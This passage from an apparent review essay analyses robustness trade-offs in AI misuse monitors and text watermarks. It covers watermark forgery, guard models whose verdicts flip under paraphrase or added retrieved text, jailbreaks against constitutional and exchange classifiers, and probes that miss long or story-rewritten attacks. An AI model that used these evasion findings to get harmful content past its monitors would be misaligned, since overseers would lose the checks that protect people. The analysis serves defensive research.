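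| Classifier | Correct under attack when the digit stays the same | Agrees with people when the digit changes |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 0% |

The last column is based on only 21 images, but the pattern held for larger changes. On 37 images with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the undefended classifier agreed with people 51% of the time and Binary-ABS 8%.

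The researchers also trained a series of classifiers to tolerate progressively larger changes, and the more tolerant ones matched people's judgments less often. This training also caused errors on changes larger than those it protected against. A classifier trained to tolerate changes of 0.2 was correct only 6% of the time when attackers could use changes of 0.3, yet it was also worse than an ordinary classifier at detecting when changes of 0.3 or more had produced a new digit.

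### Why ordinary accuracy hides the problem

All the classifiers in the table were 99% accurate on unaltered digits, so a standard test would not have revealed their excess tolerance. MNIST contains neat, centred digits and rarely includes an image halfway between a 3 and a 5, so a classifier can ignore the details that decide such cases and still score well.

Tramèr and colleagues built a small mathematical model of how this happens. A simplified version has two features:

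- x₁ is either +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ is either +1 or −1. It has little to do with the label in the world at large, but in the tidied training data it nearly always has the same sign as x₁.

A classifier that looks only at x₂ will be right on almost all the data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its output, so it seems accurate and robust. But a change of slightly more than 1/2 can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, without changing the output. The number of bright pixels in an image is a real example of a feature like x₂. It should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and small changes to the pixels cannot remove it.

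A misuse monitor could learn a similar shortcut. If all its harmful training examples are about explosives and all its harmless ones are about cooking, it can do well by recognising the topic. Rewording rarely changes the topic, so the monitor will pass paraphrase tests. Its developers will discover the problem only when they test it on harmless questions about explosives.

When Tramèr and colleagues added variety to the digit training images by rotating and shifting them, the tolerant classifiers agreed with people more often. However, those trained against large changes still did worse than a classifier with no defence.

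### Synonyms, antonyms and the scope of the argument

The same trade-off between errors occurs in text. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested language classifiers on tasks such as deciding whether two questions are duplicates. One classifier correctly labeled two questions about the difference between analog and digital as duplicates. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one question was enough to change that label. When "difference" was replaced with "sameness" instead, the classifier still labeled the questions duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

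In their main experiment, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared several ways of training BERT, a widely used language model. SAFER trains the model on sentences with randomly substituted synonyms, and A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training. The balanced method, a form of contrastive training, pulls the model's internal representation of a sentence towards versions with synonyms and pushes it away from versions with antonyms.

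| Training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed | Accuracy on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 84.4% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 84.7% |

Successful synonym attacks cause sensitivity errors, and successful antonym attacks cause invariance errors. SAFER made far fewer sensitivity errors but more invariance errors, the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues predicted. A2T removed over a third of the successful synonym attacks with no increase in successful antonym attacks. With another language model, RoBERTa, A2T again removed about a third, and the success rate of antonym attacks rose by only about one percentage point. Some tolerance therefore added few or no invariance errors, even though the training included no antonyms.

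The balanced method reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, so reducing one does not always increase the other. It worked because the developers trained the model on examples of changes that matter as well as changes that do not. But it stopped far fewer synonym attacks than SAFER did, so a developer choosing between the two would still have to decide which error matters more. The test attacks also swapped in antonyms much as the training had, so the result does not show that the model would detect other changes in meaning, such as an added "not" or a changed number.

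The original argument therefore applies to tolerance based on similar form rather than similar meaning. Such tolerance causes errors when it extends to inputs that should get a different label. It can cause few errors when it stops short of those inputs, or when the developers have trained the detector to tell them apart.

### How a text watermark works

Text watermarks are a second case, with a different attacker. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company puts into its model's writing so that a detector can later flag the text as the company's own. Someone who wants to pass off the model's writing as human tries to remove the watermark, which causes a missed detection. A forger who wants to blame the company for something its model never wrote tries to trigger a false alarm.

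Many watermarks use a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and make a fresh division at each step. In a common version, the division depends on the key and on the previous token, a token being a word or part of one. As the model writes, it slightly favours green tokens. The detector, which has the same key, reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a text of T tokens with G green ones gets the score

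z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

The detector's score measures how far the number of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. A 200-token text from another source should have about 100 green tokens. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, the detector flags the text only if at least 129 tokens are green.

The detector must tolerate some editing, or anyone could remove the watermark by changing a few words. It does this by counting green tokens. Suppose 145 of the 200 tokens are green, which gives a score of 6.4. Replacing a token can change its own colour and that of the next token, whose list depended on it. Three replacements therefore change the colour of at most six tokens, and the score is still at least 5.5. The calculation is the same whether the new words are synonyms or reverse the meaning of the text, because the detector counts only colours.

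### Text that the model never wrote

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily forgers could exploit this tolerance. In one example, a watermarked biography of Alan Turing scored 5.98. The researchers changed his dates of birth and death, made him American, and replaced his work in chemistry with musicology. The score was still 5.98, so the detector would have attributed the false biography to the model.

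The researchers then used automatic edits to make small changes that altered the meaning of texts with a green-list watermark known as KGW. Of the edited texts, 94% still scored above the detection threshold of 4. The researchers read 100 of them and found that 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. In another test, they inserted offensive words into texts with each of three watermarks. They could typically add over 20% of a text's original length before the detector stopped recognising the watermark.

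This result follows almost directly from the usual definition of a robust watermark, which requires the detector to recognise, with high probability, every text within a given number of edits of the original, including texts in which someone has added "not". The digit classifier's certificate had the same flaw, since it also guaranteed the same verdict for every input within a radius, even where the meaning changed.

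Pang and colleagues also found that more robust watermarks allowed more insertions. This supports the prediction that wide flagging makes alarms easier to force, although the watermarks they compared also differed in other ways. They concluded that such forgery is inevitable with a robust watermark, and advised against using one alone as proof of where a text came from. They suggested adding a digital signature, which a forger cannot make for altered text without the company's private key. However, anybody can invalidate an existing signature by changing a single character of the text.

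### Teaching a watermark which edits matter

*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark designed to survive paraphrasing but not a change of meaning. Its green list depends on the meaning of the whole text, so if a forger changes the meaning, the detector computes a different list and the old green tokens no longer match it. Most earlier schemes based the list only on the preceding words, so a forger who changed "good" to "bad" at the end of a text would have left almost all the watermark intact.

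The researchers trained the model that produces the lists on triplets. Each contained an original text x, a paraphrase x⁺ and a distorted version x⁻, with reversed sentiment or added hate speech. The training penalty was

max(0, s(x, x⁻) − s(x, x⁺) + m),

where s measures how similar the outputs for two texts are, and m is a margin. The penalty falls to zero once the paraphrase is more similar to the original than the distorted text is, by at least m.

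The table gives results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Here, AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase (or forgery) scores higher than a randomly chosen text with no watermark. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC should be high for paraphrases, which should keep the watermark, and low for forgeries, which should lose it.

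| Watermark | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech added |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PostMark | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Contrastive | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The contrastive watermark tolerated paraphrase almost as well as KGW and disappeared after both kinds of forgery. PostMark, which inserts extra words into a text, survived paraphrasing better, but a language model judge rated its text clearly worse.

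The test forgeries were of the same kinds as the training examples. Giving Turing a false date of birth neither reverses the sentiment of his biography nor adds hate speech, so these results do not show whether the watermark would disappear after such a change. When the watermark does disappear, the detector cannot distinguish the forgery from text that was never watermarked. The missing watermark protects the company from blame but gives it no evidence that someone tampered with its text.

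### Two signals instead of one

In *DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a trained model produces two watermark signals that are nearly the same for benign text and very different for malicious text. While the language model writes, the system uses one signal for benign passages and the other for malicious ones. The detector checks for the watermark as usual and also measures how strongly the two signals disagree. If a text has a watermark and the signals disagree strongly, it may be a forgery.

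Averaged over two datasets and two language models, KGW had an AUC of 0.93 on paraphrase and 0.50 on forgery. DualGuard averaged 0.94 across both threats, with 0.95 on paraphrase and 0.93 on forgery. (KGW's paraphrase score is higher than in the previous table because the two studies used different texts and paraphrasing methods.)

The paraphrase AUC measures how well a detector separates paraphrased watermarked text from human writing, while the forgery AUC measures how well it separates forgeries from honest paraphrases, both made from watermarked text. KGW's forgery AUC of 0.50 therefore means that it gave forgeries and paraphrases similar scores, as one would expect from a detector that only counts colours.

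An AUC of 0.93 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no company would use. When the threshold was set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest paraphrases, DualGuard caught 26% to 78% of forgeries, depending on the dataset and language model.

A more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues defined malicious text using a classifier for negative sentiment, both to divide the training data and to select the test forgeries. On one dataset, the classifier scored forged texts 99 out of 100 on average and honest paraphrases 26. A detector could do well on this test just by measuring sentiment. The researchers did try combining KGW with a separate classifier, which achieved an AUC of only 0.52 on forgery, but that classifier looked for toxicity. The sentiment classifier would have been a fairer comparison.

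They also tested whether the detector could tell forgeries from malicious text that the model itself had written, which sentiment alone could not do. DualGuard's AUC was 0.87, while KGW's was close to 0.5. This is better evidence that the pair of signals reflects something about the text's history as well as its tone.

Even DualGuard had a small trade-off between handling paraphrase and detecting the kind of forgery the researchers tested. When they removed the part of the training that made the signals diverge on malicious text, its AUC on paraphrase rose from 0.968 to 0.973 on one dataset and from 0.976 to 0.992 on the other, but its AUC on forgery fell below 0.5 on both.

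A newer watermark called Cocktail does not try to judge meaning. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, gave every token two signals. The lists for the robust signal depend on only the previous token, so an edit does little damage. Those for the fragile signal depend on all the preceding text, so an edit disrupts everything after it. The detector gives one of three verdicts:

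- **Intact:** both signals are strong.
- **Tampered:** the robust signal is strong and the fragile one is weak.
- **No watermark:** the robust signal is weak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, Cocktail's recall on tampered text was over 66 percentage points higher than the best single-signal watermark's. But "tampered" covers any edit that a reader could see, so correcting a spelling mistake can lead to the same verdict as reversing a conclusion. The design also suggests that Cocktail may miss edits near the end of a text, because they have few later tokens to disrupt.

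### What the replies refute

The newer watermarks show that a watermark can survive paraphrasing and still restrict forgers. The contrastive watermark was about as robust to paraphrase as KGW, but it disappeared after two kinds of forgery. DualGuard and Cocktail kept a robust watermark and added a second signal to reveal that someone had altered the text.

These results do not refute the argument of Tramèr and colleagues, which concerns a single verdict that stays constant within a misaligned distance. The researchers avoided that problem by changing the distance or adding a verdict. The lemma from Tramèr and colleagues also helps explain the limits of the results. A measure of meaning can be no better than the classifier it amounts to, so a watermark trained to detect changes of sentiment should be expected to detect those changes, but not necessarily others. A forger can still look for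 harmful changes that preserve the sentiment, such as a wrong dose in a cheerful article about medicine.

In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on detecting watermarks that alter an image only subtly. Under a certain attack, the rates of missed watermarks and false attributions must add up to at least a minimum, whatever the detector. That minimum shrinks towards zero as the watermark changes the image more, so the proof does not rule out reliable watermarks in general.

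Tolerance can have a cost even when it follows meaning perfectly. Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, analysed a detector that must treat all texts with the same meaning alike. Suppose there are K possible meanings, the model expresses meaning k with probability P(k), and the detector may falsely flag any human text with a probability of at most α. If the watermark leaves the model's choice of words statistically unchanged, the lowest possible rate of missed detections is

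the sum over k of max(0, P(k) − α).

The detector can tell a watermarked text from a human text with the same meaning only by its match with the random secret. It may therefore flag each meaning for at most a share α of the possible secrets. With 50 equally likely meanings and α at 1%, the detector can recognise at most half of the watermarked texts. With 100 or more, this limit disappears. Treating more texts as equivalent leaves fewer distinct meanings, and so fewer ways to hide a watermark. In practice, PASA groups individual tokens by meaning and adds up the evidence over a whole text, which makes detection much easier. Ai and He tested PASA on edits that preserve meaning, but not on forgeries.

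Misuse monitors do not face this last limit because they look for harm in what the text says, while a watermark detector has to find a mark that is separate from the meaning. A misuse monitor would lose no accuracy by giving the same verdict to two requests with the same harmful meaning, but it is difficult to learn which requests those are.

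## Misuse monitors that must recognise reworded harm

The tolerant digit classifiers failed to detect changes that mattered. Many misuse monitors have the opposite fault, and their output changes when someone rewords the same content. Developers can widen the range of text a monitor flags to include rewordings of harmful content, but they risk flagging more harmless text.

### How often a rewording changes the verdict

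Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models, which are misuse monitors that anyone can download and run. They used a larger and a smaller version of each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard scores a language model's answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and flags it if the score is below 0.5.

The researchers had a small language model write several paraphrases of each answer and discard any whose meaning it judged to have changed. They counted a flip when at least one remaining paraphrase got the opposite verdict from the original. They also grouped the answers by the guard's score for the original as clearly unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) or clearly safe (0.75 or more).

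| Guard model | Flips, clearly unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, clearly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, larger | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, larger | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, smaller | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, larger | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, smaller | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

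The first column matters most to someone trying to get harmful answers past a monitor. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the answers it rated clearly unsafe had a paraphrase that it passed, while fewer than 1% of the answers it rated clearly safe had a paraphrase that it flagged.

These rates are easy to overinterpret because they count sets of paraphrases, not single paraphrases. They measure how often someone who can try several wordings will find one that works. If each paraphrase had an independent 2% chance of flipping the verdict, a set of ten would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing at least one flip. Several rates in the first column are also simple fractions, such as a half and three quarters, which suggests that few answers fell into that group.

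Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning too. The larger Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The second sentence allows for authorised visitors, so the different scores may be correct. The researchers also checked their judging model on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the model labelled equivalent, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Keeping only the model's most confident verdicts raises that share.

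More recent monitors look steadier. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that check instructions to AI agents, using six kinds of English rewording. The rewordings changed the verdicts little more than the guards' own random variation did. Recall fell in only one combination of guard and rewording, by 1.3 percentage points. A polite, wordy style lowered one guard's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3. These figures do not contradict the earlier ones, because this work counted individual verdicts and used different inputs, but they do show that a large flip rate is not inherent to misuse monitors. Neither set of tests included a search for wordings that would get through.

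A verdict can also change when the request stays the same but harmless text is added beside it. Many AI systems look up documents and add them to the user's request. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests. The five monitors they tested changed their verdicts on 10.9% of the requests on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. One passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Neither longer reasoning nor a warning about the added documents helped much.

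### Consistent and wrong

Pinneri and Louizos went on to train the guards to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. For n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, the training penalty was

(|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n,

where t is a target score for the whole set. Since nobody had labelled the answers, the target had to come from the guard's own scores, and the obvious choice is their mean.

Suppose a guard gives five versions of an unsafe answer the scores 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. It flags the first three and passes the other two. Training the guard to score every version near the mean of 0.55 makes it consistent, but it then passes all five.

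Pinneri and Louizos saw the same thing in their experiments. Training towards the mean pushed safety scores upwards, and some guards stopped rating anything as clearly unsafe. The researchers therefore designed a target that depends on how the scores are spread:

1. Convert each score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores close to 0 and 1.
2. Use the quartiles to check whether a few scores lie far above or far below the rest.
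3. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the others, set the target at the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, set it at the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, use the 40th, which leans slightly towards caution.

In the example, the two high scores are the outliers, so the target is 0.30 and the guard learns to flag all five versions. The next table compares this skew-aware target with the mean and the median. Its accuracy figures are relative changes, measured on human-labelled answers.

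| Target | Flips on ambiguous answers, larger guards | Flips on ambiguous answers, smaller guards | Accuracy, larger guards | Accuracy, smaller guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.8% | 3.2% | −0.7% | −1.3% |
| Median | 30.6% | 12.0% | −0.6% | −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | 31.7% | +2.8% | +2.4% |

A developer who looked only at consistency on ambiguous answers would have picked the mean as the target, which made the guards less accurate. The skew-aware target left more flips on ambiguous answers, but it still cut each guard's average flip rate by 45% to 81%. It also raised accuracy in five of the six guards and barely changed it in the sixth.

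One pair of sentences shows why the two measures can give different results. Before training, the larger Llama Guard gave scores of 0.94 and 0.90 to two versions of a claim that women avoid computer science because it is too hard for them, so it was consistent but passed both. After training, it gave them 0.44 and 0.40 and flagged both.

The mean target mostly widened the passed region, while the skew-aware target widened the flagged region around unsafe answers. Tolerance in flagging should make false alarms more likely, and there was some sign of this when the researchers tested answers rewritten in styles absent from the training, including legalese and pirate talk. Flips on clearly unsafe answers fell in all six guards. Flips on clearly safe answers fell in three guards but rose in the other three, from 6.5% to 10.0% in the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% in the smaller one, and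 from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite Guardian.

Those comparisons can't support strong conclusions, since training moves answers from one group to another and the rates before and after cover different answers. The researchers also rescaled ShieldGemma's scores in a way that left every verdict unchanged. Its flip rate on ambiguous answers still dropped from 50% to 3%, because different answers now counted as ambiguous.

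### Disguising the harmless examples too

Anthropic's first published misuse monitors of this kind got their tolerance from varied training examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the monitor should block or allow. A language model wrote requests and answers for each entry. The researchers then translated these examples, paraphrased them or wrapped them in known jailbreaks, among other changes meant to preserve the meaning, and often combined several of these changes.

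The training data included transformed versions of harmless examples as well as harmful ones. If only the harmful examples had been transformed, the classifier could have learned to flag the transformation itself, a shortcut like judging a digit by how many pixels are bright. It would then have flagged a harmless question in translation and perhaps missed a harmful one in plain English.

In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of transformations and compared the classifiers at the same false positive rate. Detection generally improved as they added transformations, so these classifiers could recognise more rewordings without flagging more harmless requests.

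The main test used questions about chemical weapons and a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, including types left out of training. The researchers removed any jailbreak that changed a question so much that even a model without safety training no longer gave a similar answer. The rest worked 86% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training and less than 5% of the time once the classifiers were added.

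The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The increase was more noticeable among chemistry questions, where harmless requests resemble harmful ones. This was still much better than an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of the company's ordinary traffic. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. That result is weak evidence of what a usable monitor can withstand, because the prototype refused so many ordinary requests.

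### Reading the answer together with the request

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the answer classifier did not receive the request. Suppose a member of the detective forum asks, "Was it the man who serves the tea?" and another replies, "Yes." Separate filters for questions and replies would miss the spoiler, because the question alone is only a guess and "Yes" alone reveals nothing.

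When Cunningham and colleagues attacked the older system again, they found that some successful disguises used the request to give ordinary words a private meaning, so the answer looked innocent to anyone who had not read the request. Others scattered the harmful question through a longer harmless text, and the request classifier missed it. The model usually had to reassemble the question to answer it, which made the harm easier to see.

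The successor, called an exchange classifier, reads the request first and then rereads the conversation as the model writes its answer. The researchers took the old request classifier, which already recognised many disguised requests, and gave it the answers too, without training it specially for this. Seeing more of the evidence made it more tolerant of rewording, so it did not have to treat a wider range of innocent-looking answers as suspicious.

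The researchers paid red-teamers to attack this system and three others, trying each time to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
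|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The two-stage version used a classifier that needs little compute to select conversations for a better one to check, and the final system added a probe. From the first row to the last, the rate of vulnerabilities fell by almost three quarters and refusals fell by almost a third. Wider recognition therefore does not always increase false alarms, although refusals did rise between the third system and the fourth, while staying below their starting level. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, so the share of traffic refused by mistake was at most the figure in the last column. These figures come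 from ordinary traffic, so they do not cover forced alarms.

The counts are very small. If the first and last systems had been equally easy to break, the last would still have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the oldest had 13 in 695,000. A gap that wide would arise by chance a little less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because red-teamers build each attempt on the previous one.

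Other things changed along with the monitors. The oldest system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions and the scheme for paying red-teamers changed after the second system, and later classifiers started from a newer language model. Cunningham and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the classifier matters far more than the model it protects. It is still unclear how much of the later improvement came from the classifiers' better underlying models and how much from their design.

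The paid red-teamers failed to get all eight answers in the required detail from the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A low rate of vulnerabilities per thousand queries therefore reflects who sent the queries as well as how well the monitor works.

### Disguises that spoil the answer

The fourth premise of the general worry about tolerance was that inputs which get past a monitor still serve the attacker's purpose. Two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried on science questions allow a rough test of this premise. They cut the model's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first disguise therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

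The premise is close to false for the first disguise, because an attacker who used it would get past the older monitor but receive answers barely better than chance. The second disguise left the attacker with half the advantage over guessing. That may be enough for someone who can check the answers, but it is much less useful to someone who can't.

Sharma and colleagues gave a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme to a model with no safety training and no monitor. Only about 16% produced a harmful answer by the programme's standard. The researchers think the figure was low because red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get them past the classifiers. A monitor that passes a question made harmless in this way has not made an error, even if the person who wrote it meant harm.

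Losses of quality compound over a long task. Sharma and colleagues modelled a novice who must complete a series of steps, with a 95% chance of success at each step given fully detailed help and a 50% chance given half the detail. They assumed that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, for an average chance of 77% per step. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from 60% to 7%. The researchers offer this only as an illustration, and real novices can ask again when something goes wrong. But it shows why a disguise that only slightly worsens each answer can still be a poor tool for a long project.

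An attack counted as a vulnerability in the red-teaming table only if the answers kept at least half their detail, so all 21 that counted satisfied the fourth premise, at least by the researchers' standard. The premise can therefore fail for most disguises and still hold for the few that a determined attacker ends up using.

### A probe for cyber misuse

A monitor that reads text may be worse at interpreting disguised text than the model it protects. A probe partly avoids this problem because it uses the protected model's activations, which can carry that model's interpretation of the text.

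In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe scores every token as Beam reads or writes it, to detect requests and help that would further a cyberattack. They trained it on about a million labelled passages from long conversations with AI agents. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model instructed to monitor text, and set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate collection.

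| | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with harm in them flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The large gap in the first row nearly disappears for whole conversations. Both monitors usually flagged conversations that contained harm, but the probe was better at locating it. The probe also flagged more passages labelled harmless, mostly in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. When the researchers read some of these passages, many appeared harmful, so some of the additional false alarms may be labelling errors. At a stricter setting, however, meant to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 80.2% of conversations containing harm, compared with 64.9% for the text monitor.

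The comparison favours the probe because a language model labelled both the probe's training data and the test data using the same elaborate procedure. The probe had learned from a million examples how that procedure labels harm, while the text monitor had only written instructions and one attempt at each passage. The text monitor did better than the probe at low false positive rates on another collection, which contained isolated requests rather than long conversations like those in the training data.

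Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on conversations in which the user asked for harmful things directly and another on conversations in which the user tried to get round the model's safeguards. They tested both on conversations of the second kind, using a version of AUC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%. The probe trained only on direct requests scored 0.910, and the one trained on adversarial requests scored 0.917. Training on adversarial wording evidently added little to a probe's ability to recognise harm expressed that way.

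The researchers also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had carried out on Beam. Of 15,507 attempts at 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The probe flagged all but 87 of these by the end of the model's answer, which would have reduced the success rate to 0.56%.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent developed its attacks without the probe in place. It was searching for inputs that Beam would answer and had no reason to prefer those the probe would pass. With the probe in place, an attacker would learn which attempts failed, drop them, and start the next round from something like the 87 that got through. A replay measures how many of the earlier attacks the new monitor catches, but not how hard it would be to find attacks it misses.

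Even the replay results are less reassuring when counted by behaviour instead of by attempt, because a person who wants help with one particular thing needs only one attack that works. Before the probe was added, at least one attack had succeeded for 77 of the 88 behaviours. With the probe, 16 behaviours still had at least one successful attack that went unflagged. The probe stopped 93% of the successful attacks, but it blocked every successful attack for only 79% of those 77 behaviours.

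### When the input changes shape

A familiar request can arrive in an unfamiliar form without being reworded, for example at the end of a very long document. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in user inputs to Google's Gemini models. They trained most of the probes on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on other kinds of input.

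An attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens in the input, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Both contained a harmful request, but in the long inputs it was a small part of the average. A natural remedy is to judge the input by its highest-scoring token, so that harmless text can't dilute the harmful part. The table shows the results for one such probe and some alternatives. The rewritten attacks are short harmful requests that a language model reworked as stories. An automatic grader checked that Gemini still gave harmful answers to them.

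| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless talk about security flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Same training, judged by highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Attention over short stretches of text | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
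| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

A monitor that judged inputs by their highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack and nearly all the rewritten ones, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If each token had an independent one in a million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, an input of that length would be flagged about 59% of the time. Tolerating surrounding text can therefore cause far more false alarms on long inputs than on short ones.

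As a compromise, the probe in the third row averages over ten-token windows and judges the input by its worst window. This reduces the effect of a single stray token and keeps a long document from diluting a harmful sentence. The probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs. The probe trained on long examples did about as well. Both missed fewer attacks than the attention probe and raised fewer false alarms than the monitor in the second row, because they better separated a harmful sentence from the text around it.

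Long inputs were easier to handle than rewritten attacks. The two probes that handled long inputs with a tolerable false positive rate still missed 35.5% and 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, compared with about 9% of the plain ones. The only probe in the table that caught nearly all the rewritten attacks also flagged most of the harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on rewritten attacks than the first two probes but flagged about a fifth of the harmless security conversations. Kramár and colleagues add that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

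## Setting the threshold

With a different threshold, each of the Gemini probes would have missed fewer attacks or flagged fewer harmless conversations, but not both. Developers have to make this choice again whenever they make a monitor more tolerant, because retraining changes the scores of harmless inputs as well as harmful ones.

### Fixing one error and reading off the other

The usual procedure starts with harmless traffic. Developers score a large collection of harmless inputs and choose the threshold λ that only a small share α of them exceed:

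Pr[T(x) > λ | x is harmless] = α.

If developers have 100,000 harmless conversations and will accept false alarms on 0.1% of them, or 100 conversations, they set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. They then run the monitor on harmful examples to measure its recall at that threshold.

Measuring a very low false positive rate requires a very large sample. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 conversations would produce about five false alarms, and chance alone will often change that number by two or more. At the same rate, a million conversations would produce about 500 false alarms, with a typical error of about 22.

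For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on traffic unrelated to security. This makes the developer's priorities explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights.

A better score can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold can't do. Alfano and colleagues compared two monitors for cyber misuse, a probe and a text monitor, at two settings. Both caught fewer harmful conversations at the stricter setting because their thresholds had moved. But the probe caught more than the text monitor at that setting because its scores were better, and the text monitor could have caught as many only by flagging more harmless conversations. Moving a threshold also can't explain why Anthropic's later misuse monitors had both fewer refusals and fewer vulnerabilities than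 the oldest one.

### When almost every flag is false

Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges a day and its monitor flags 0.05% of them. That makes 50,000 flags a day, or one every 1.7 seconds. If one exchange in a million is harmful, only 100 a day are harmful. Even if the monitor catches all 100, the other 49,900 flags are false.

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Harmful exchanges per day | Highest possible share of correct flags |
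|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 20% |

In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

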